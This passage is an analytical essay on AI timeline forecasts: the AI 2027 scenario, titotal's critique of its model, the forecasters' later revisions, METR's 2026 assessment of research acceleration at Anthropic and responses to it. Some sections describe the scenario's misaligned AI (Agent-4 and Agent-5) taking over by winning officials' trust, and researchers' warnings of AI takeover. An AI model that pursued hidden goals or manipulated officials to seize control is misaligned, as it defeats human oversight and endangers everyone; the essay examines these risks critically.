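| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

### Where the data stop

Only the first date in the table is based on a fitted trend. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if METR's time-horizon trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled human years. They were highly uncertain whether that would be enough for a superhuman coder.

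For each milestone after the superhuman coder, AI 2027 estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it unaided, then shortened that time to account for help from AI. Nobody has observed either the unaided time or the AI speedup for these transitions. The nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence therefore come from a quantitative model whose inputs are judgements.

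In the scenario, the step from AI research to all other fields takes one month, from November to December 2027. Agent-5 has had no explicit training in most of these fields, but it can quickly teach itself to outperform the top experts. The scenario makes this step, the fourth link in the chain of inference, by assuming that Agent-5 has a very general ability to learn.

The takeover itself has even weaker support. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their account of how Agent-4's goals develop "best-guess speculation", and they think it quite plausible that such a system would care about humans to some extent. They compare predicting its strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the group chose what it thought most likely on the main points, including misalignment, then filled in details it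 knew to be unlikely, such as the AI's specific goals.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue, however, that the takeover would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already have reasons to trust it and to fear China. The fifth link therefore depends less on extraordinary social skill and more on what governments choose to do.

The choice of 2027 partly reflects the writing process. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the group set the story's dates, and most of the formal modelling came later. His view had shifted by publication, but a co-author recalls, in a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later.

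### A curve that reaches infinity

The original timelines model estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive. Its simpler method starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic each guessed the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was ten years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The model then calculates when the horizon reaches the required length, moves that date earlier to account for AI's help with research, and repeats the calculation many times with different values.

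The forecasters put 45% of their probability on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This assumption matters more than almost anything else in the model. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months, METR's long-run figure. The second then takes 6.3 months and the third about 5.7, and the time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)^2 + \dots + 7(0.9)^{n-1} = 70\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

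As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 70 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 70 months, or into 45 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does in the model. The table starts at 15 minutes and compares this curve with ordinary exponential growth, counting 167 working hours to the month.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 7 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
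|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 70 months | 46 months |
| 1 working year | 13.0 | 91 months | 52 months |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | 114 months | 57 months |
| 1,000 working years | 22.9 | 161 months | 64 months |
| 1 million working years | 32.9 | 230 months | 68 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's guesses about the required horizon differ by a factor of 80. This difference changes the forecast date by nearly four years on the exponential curve and by about a year on the superexponential one.

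The starting point matters just as little. If AI's time horizon today were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching ten working years would take about 21 years longer on the exponential curve and about one year longer on the superexponential curve. When someone tried this with the published code, which mixes several kinds of curve, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still 2026. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve, and only weakly on what AI can do today.

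### Titotal's critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal did most to expose this, in a very long critique published in June 2025. Titotal objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% figure as exactly known and had given few reasons for it. One of those reasons, that companies now release models sooner after training them, counted against their case, because earlier releases make progress look faster than it really is. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

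The forecasters defended the curve at greater length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December 2025. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that only superexponential growth can reach infinity in a finite time. They also argue that long tasks have more in common than short ones do. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same skill at planning, splitting up work and correcting mistakes. They now think they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

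The argument from infinity is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. It does not show that the bend comes between 15 minutes and a few months, the range that determines the forecast date, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It may not even show that the horizon becomes infinite. METR measures how often the AI succeeds, not whether it outperforms a human, so a system could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon if its success rate fell on very long tasks. The original write-up acknowledged this. The argument from shared skills is stronger, but it assumes that models will acquire general planning ability, which critics of the wider inference doubt.

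#### Faults in the model

Titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI was helping research go about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain was between 3% and 30%. A bug in how the code phased in AI's contribution caused the discrepancy. Because that contribution sped up every curve in the model, even the one labelled "exponential" was superexponential.

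The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated method. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and added estimates for the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster supplied directly. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those dates. The fit was weak evidence in any case, because the forecasters had guessed the score at which the curve would level off. When titotal estimated that score from the data, the curve had already nearly reached it.

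The group had also been sharing a graph of the time-horizon forecast that did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was only a rough illustration. After plotting real simulation runs beside it, he agreed that it did not represent them.

#### Six stories for the same data

Titotal's most general argument was that very different forecasts fit the data about equally well. METR's graph then had 11 points. Titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart, but by 2030 one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

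Titotal then drew six curves, giving a plausible explanation for each but endorsing none, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
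| Growth speeds up gently, as in the simplest curve that fits all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | never | never |

Later measurements have ruled out the two fastest projections. In spring 2026 the best 80% time horizon was about four hours, far short of a month and a half. The other four projections remain possible and range from 2027 to never.

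#### What the forecasters conceded

The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. Correcting these errors and a few smaller ones moved the simpler method's median, using Lifland's values, from August 2027 to November 2029. The bug titotal found accounts for nine months of the shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters liked the argument about many curves and wrote that it would have fit well on their own blog.

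Titotal and the forecasters still disagreed about how to use such a model. Titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on it, and should look for plans that hold up whatever AI does. The forecasters reply that nobody can avoid betting on a date. Law school, for instance, has a large cost now and benefits spread over decades, so ignoring AI when deciding whether to go amounts to assuming that it will arrive late. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third party's reply, recommends titotal's technical analysis but calls the philosophical conclusion overconfident.

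Titotal was right about the model, since errors of more than two years are large when the forecast event is supposedly two years away. The critique shows that the data do not favour 2027, but it does not show that they rule it out, and a corrected chance of 30% is still high enough to matter to someone choosing a career.

### The dates move

In December 2025, the group replaced the whole model with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, whose three stages end with automated coding, automated research taste, and superintelligence. The first milestone is now the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still uses the time horizon to date this milestone, by estimating how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need.

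The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The forecasters acknowledge that these improvements in modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The results clashed with Kokotajlo's own sense that automated coding was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

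#### One parameter, two decades

The new model let users choose how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon gets. Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this setting alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the right value. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that purely exponential growth gave a date of 2035 on their own settings, and that the model also allows slower growth, which can delay the date indefinitely.

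Kwa built an alternative in about 15 hours, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon. It tracks $f$, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $C$ is compute, $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The number $v$ determines how quickly further progress automates the rest. Humans work only on the tasks that remain, so a workforce $L$ provides $L/(1-f)$ units of labour for each of them. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labour as it would with no AI. The extra labour raises $S$, which raises $f$.

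Kwa assumed no superexponential growth in the horizon and no complete automation, and the median date for 99% automation was still 2032. A model can therefore give a date in the early 2030s without a curve that reaches infinity. Kwa's result depends on inputs that were educated guesses, including that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026.

#### Two updates in 2026

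The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the dates earlier again. METR's enlarged task suite showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about half a year earlier. Part of the shift in his forecast therefore came from his new view of what an automated coder requires.

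By August the group had decided that the time horizon corresponding to an automated coder was too uncertain to rely on. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two large weaknesses of the method: nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether it is finite, and people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

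Coding uplift is their favourite. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the gain, $u - 1$, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is now $u$, the gain doubles every $T$ months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait in months is

$$T \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's central values were $u = 2$ and $T = 5$. These give 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months from August 2026 and end in May 2028.

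The weak point is the uplift, $u$. A METR study of developers found speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks are too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. With the doubling time held at five months, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 moves it to September 2027. This spread of under three years is far narrower than the two decades Kwa found. The doubling time is also a problem because it relies heavily on what employees report. Lifland and colleagues argue that reports from employees who always exaggerate would still show the trend, as long as the exaggeration doesn't grow over time.

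The table gives the two forecasters' overall medians for the automated coder, which also take into account factors outside the model. The August figures assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates in August, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods shared the rest of the model, including its assumptions about future compute and research.

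### How the 2025 predictions fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project concluded that measurable progress up to the end of 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in its scenario.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
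| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Progress on the time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical timeline-model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the misdrawn graph that the group had published. A reader who relied on the graph would have thought the forecast was failing, even though progress was keeping pace with the model.

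The forecast for AI's contribution to research also scored badly, partly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate for early 2025. In the comments below the grades, it attributed the change to a trial METR ran after AI 2027 was published, in which experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. As a result, its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year, even though AI had become more useful in between.

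The overall figure of 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, where progress was mostly on schedule. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in compute and staff slows as the group expects. By August 2026 the forecasters had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

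These are good results for predictions that most people would have called extreme in April 2025, even allowing for the fact that the forecasters graded themselves. But 2025 was the easy part to predict, because the scenario's dramatic claims begin in 2027. No prediction graded so far concerns an AI that does research better than people or that works against its developers. The time horizon at the end of 2026 will be an earlier test. In a typical run of the original model, AI can by then complete three-week tasks with 80% reliability.

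### Evidence or guesswork?

Forecasters who never revised their estimates would be ignoring the evidence, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. This group has revised its forecasts in both directions, published its reasons and paid its critics. The April update is the clearest case of a revision based on evidence, since most of its stated reasons were new measurements.

The December revision is harder to attribute to evidence. Over the preceding eight months, horizons had grown at almost exactly the pace of a typical *AI 2027* run, yet the forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The data only loosely constrain a forecast that can move that far while its main indicator stays on track. In August the forecasters changed their methods a great deal but their dates only a little. The estimate may be settling, or they may already have had a date in mind when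 they chose the new inputs.

The forecasters' own ranges are wide because the data settle so little. In August Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. A two-year shift in the median is small compared with that 43-year range, and should be expected from a forecaster as unsure as Lifland claims to be. Quoting only the median, "January 2030", is misleading because it makes an uncertain estimate look like a measurement.

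The revisions have all concerned when AI will reach certain levels of ability. The model ends at superintelligence and has no parameter for whether a superintelligent system would try to take control.

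## The November 2026 forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its August dates, which were less than three months old, and announced that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers during 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an assessment of Anthropic that METR had published five days earlier.

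Earlier forecasts had little data on the third step in the argument, in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up. Forecasters estimated when this would happen from coding benchmarks and guesses about how much AI helps. METR went inside a company to measure the speed-up directly.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The team did not try the unreleased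 models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main evidence that outsiders can inspect is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. The estimate depends a good deal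 on these models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting acceleration.

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out choices such as which models to include in the fit. When METR varied its analysis, including its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, but it is an extreme, since most versions gave estimates near two.

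Two other analyses give 1.4. METR got that figure when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic had been progressing unusually slowly before and was catching up, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the other analysis, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for that jump, the rest of the line is much less steep.

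Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the index is only the part of METR's analysis that readers can see, and was never the main reason for its conclusion. METR had sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and said that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster.

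Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. One reason to trust it is that its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, contradicted its host, Anthropic. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version, and thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it sets at two years of progress in one. The statement is some evidence, since Anthropic holds all the data, but a company about to sell shares also benefits from appearing to progress quickly.

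### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

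The public evidence that AI accounts for a large share of the speed-up is mostly circumstantial. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff used emoji to report how much the best internal model sped up their work. The October average was about 12 times, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence. It also found that AI mostly helps people do research and cannot yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

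A twelvefold speed-up of staff sounds inconsistent with a twofold speed-up of the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two could fit together. Overall capability depends on effective compute $E$, the product of training compute $C$ and the efficiency of algorithms $M$. Growth rates of a product add up, so

$$g_E = g_M + g_C$$

If $g_E$ doubles while $g_C$ stays the same, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth, so $g_M$ must rise by a factor of $2 + g_C/g_M$, using the original growth rates. That factor is 2.5 if training compute used to contribute half as much growth as algorithms, and 3 if it contributed equally. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

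Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{LK}$. If $K$ stays on its old trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a gain in labour of roughly ten times, close to what staff reported.

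The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra's calculation assumes that AI is causing the doubling and works out how much AI must be helping, so it cannot confirm that AI is the cause. It does show that, if AI is the cause, it would have to be speeding up researchers a great deal, which is a specific claim that critics can dispute.

### From a speed-up to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones. The first is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

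The bar for SAR is a little lower than the name suggests. The definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI, so a company could reach SAR and still get more done by keeping some of its researchers. TED-AI is a far broader claim. SAR belongs to the third link in the chain of inference and TED-AI to the fourth.

The new forecast starts from the estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's index result leads to the same number. The new rate exceeds the old one by 0.9, and if AI accounts for 80% of the excess, then AI alone gives a speed-up of

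$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

The rounded figure of "about twice" would give 1.8. Under the same formula, the result is much more sensitive to the doubts about METR's estimate than to this rounding.

| Overall speed-up | AI's part, if AI causes 80% of the excess | AI's part, if AI causes half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

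If the overall speed-up is 1.3 or 1.4, AI's part in it is close to what some specialists already expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A speed-up of 1.7 is well above that, and Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

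#### The simple extrapolations

The group first tried several methods that each extend one recent trend.

The research-taste method assumes that the recent rate of progress stays constant and estimates when AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments will reach the level SAR requires. The result is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method does not include any speedup of research by AI, so the dates are early only because the recent rate is so high.

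Another method extends the speed-ups that staff report along an exponential curve, which puts SAR in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think the exponential may be too cautious and the self-reports too optimistic. A third method uses Anthropic's figures for how much of its research and development AI carries out at various levels of automation. According to these figures, Claude led almost none of the work in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, with humans supervising. Continuing the trend puts SAR in late 2027, but a few months of data from one company are a weak basis for projecting another year ahead.

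The fourth method looks at how much AI's help with software research grows with each extra point on the capabilities index. The growth factor per point seems to have been rising. If it keeps rising linearly, SAR arrives in December 2027, assuming the staff reports are accurate. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the speed-up is recent, so the growth has been steeper and the date is July 2027.

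Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. It predicts superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can make AI progress accelerate, which would put SAR some time in 2027. Whether software alone can do this is disputed, so the model adds little to the case for that date.

#### The filtered model

The simple methods are of little use for forecasting what happens after SAR, so the group returned to its full model, which simulates many futures with different values for the uncertain inputs. The group kept the inputs' original probability distributions but discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after the post appeared.

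| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff-reported speed-up, exponential | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered for 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The filtered date is earlier than the others partly because AI keeps speeding up research in the full model. The simulations that pass the filter also tend to start with strong AI, which already matched the median human researcher in research taste by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most simulations that reached 1.7 by November had risen faster than a start of 1.2 in May would allow.

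A filter of this kind is a standard way to learn from new data, but it relies on the observed value and the model, and both are in doubt here. It uses 1.7 as the observed value, although METR would accept anything from 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. And when an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may well be wrong, in which case the few simulations that match are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues discuss why the model failed but reach no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions.

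All of them now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The simple methods give dates of 2027 or mid-2028, but nearly all of them rely on evidence from the same few months at Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate or in the staff reports would shift several of these dates at once. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

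The TED-AI forecast depends on a strong assumption about the fourth link. If TED-AI comes after SAR, its probability cannot exceed the probability of SAR multiplied by the chance that TED-AI follows before the year ends. A forecaster who gives TED-AI 50% must therefore think that, if SAR arrives in 2027, the jump to every other field has at least an even chance of happening that year.

### Warnings of takeover

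Several people quickly connected these dates to AI takeover, though under different conditions. Lifland and colleagues argue that if a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or greatly slow frontier development. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and they write that using a misaligned SAR to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe.

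Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, went further. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, quotes him as seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Christiano was describing the risk on the current course, and "material" could cover a wide range of probabilities. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

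Cotra described METR's report as the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Shlegeris, who came closest to giving a number for takeover, sees about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year and thinks that AIs would then probably take over. If "probably" means more than half, the chance of a takeover by superintelligence built within the year is above one in six.

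METR's findings bear on when such systems might exist but not on what they would want, so these warnings rely on arguments from before November for the fifth link. Someone who doubted those arguments in October can accept every number in METR's report and still doubt that takeover would follow. They should find the question more pressing after the report, though, because there is less time to settle it.

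### Tadepalli's objections

The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data and at first largely confirmed it. Two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had become much less comfortable with that conclusion.

#### Automating AI research is not superintelligence

The first objection concerns the fourth link, the step from SAR to TED-AI. Models like the AI Futures Project's treat this step as one more research milestone, so anything that brings SAR closer also brings TED-AI closer. People with long timelines usually dispute this. They expect progress in other fields to be slowed by work outside AI research, such as collecting data about tasks that nobody can score automatically. METR measured how fast AI is automating AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their view.

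This is correct, and it weakens the forecast of TED-AI much more than the forecast of SAR. METR itself limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and said the link to broader ability was uncertain. Tadepalli thinks a bottleneck on fuzzy tasks is plausible but has not studied it closely, and does not claim that the step will fail. Defenders can answer that a superhuman researcher would work out how to build AI that excels in other fields, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027* when it designs Agent-5. That may be so, but METR's data are not evidence for it.

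#### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli considers this a serious gap. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more compute, so a company that saw large gains from AI would almost certainly have raised experiment compute above its old trend.

In Cotra's formula, the pace is $\sqrt{LK}$, so if $K$ is twice what the old trend would give, reaching the same pace takes only half as much extra labour. The required increase in labour falls from a factor of four to nine to a factor of two to four and a half. Tadepalli uses a more detailed model by Greenblatt, which predicts overall progress 1.24 times as fast if experiment compute grows at twice its trend and nothing else changes.

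That is about a quarter of the 0.9 by which METR's index exceeds 1, and more than the 20% that METR attributes to all causes other than AI. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter roughly as much as AI's help. If the two contribute equally, AI's part in the table above falls from 1.72 to 1.45, or to 1.2 if the true overall speed-up is 1.4.

The split between these two causes matters for the forecast because a better model immediately helps to build the next one, while extra experiment compute has to come from new chips or be taken from other uses. A company can only keep doubling the share of its compute that goes to experiments for so long. Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew, so they can only say that the objection is plausible. METR considered whether experiment compute would be a bottleneck over the next 12 months and saw no sign of it, but that doesn't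 show whether extra compute helped to cause the past year's speed-up.

#### Would anyone fire 98% of the researchers?

Tadepalli also doubts the large labour gains that staff report. In the earlier analysis, a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher was enough for an overall speed-up of about 1.6 from AI. But if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models.

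The 98% figure assumes that a team's effective speed grows with the square root of its size, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and get in each other's way. Making everyone seven times as fast is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people, so one forty-ninth of the staff, or about 2%, could match the original team's speed. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount. Under the same rule, that implies a speed-up of $\sqrt{1/0.6}$, or about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, that speed-up makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

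The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped them, and Anthropic's best internal models may be more useful than OpenAI's. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is far too big for these differences to explain easily. Both numbers also come from people's guesses about their own work, and someone who has just finished a week's work in a day may report that as the normal gain.

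Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which many people had stopped counting as a leader. Its Gemini 4 models have since caught up with the public models of Anthropic and OpenAI on benchmarks. If strong internal models were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. But public releases are weak evidence of how good each company's internal models are, so this counts only modestly against the view that internal models have a large effect on progress.

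### Davidson's feedback loop

Faster research today does not by itself lead to superintelligence. For that, progress has to keep accelerating after AI takes over AI research, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a separate question and breaks the process into a loop with three stages:

1. A higher score on the capabilities index gives a company more AI research labour.
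2. More labour produces more total research effort.
3. More research effort produces a higher score, and the loop begins again.

A simple calculation shows what is at issue. Suppose a gain of one unit in capability leads, after one trip round the loop, to a further gain of $k$ units. If $k$ is below 1, each round adds less than the last, and the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.8$, the total gain levels off at five times the original. If $k$ is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, so progress accelerates even if the company buys no more chips. All three stages contribute to $k$, so one weak stage can limit it even when the other two are strong.

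Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than it seemed before METR's report. The index rose by about two years' worth of progress, and Davidson would have expected a rise of that size to add far less research labour. Tadepalli's doubts also apply most strongly to this stage, because the evidence for so much extra labour is largely the same as the evidence for a large AI share.

Davidson's view of the second stage has changed only slightly. The pace of progress roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that more labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling does not test that view. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case even very clever researchers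 would have to wait for the compute. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its assessment changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

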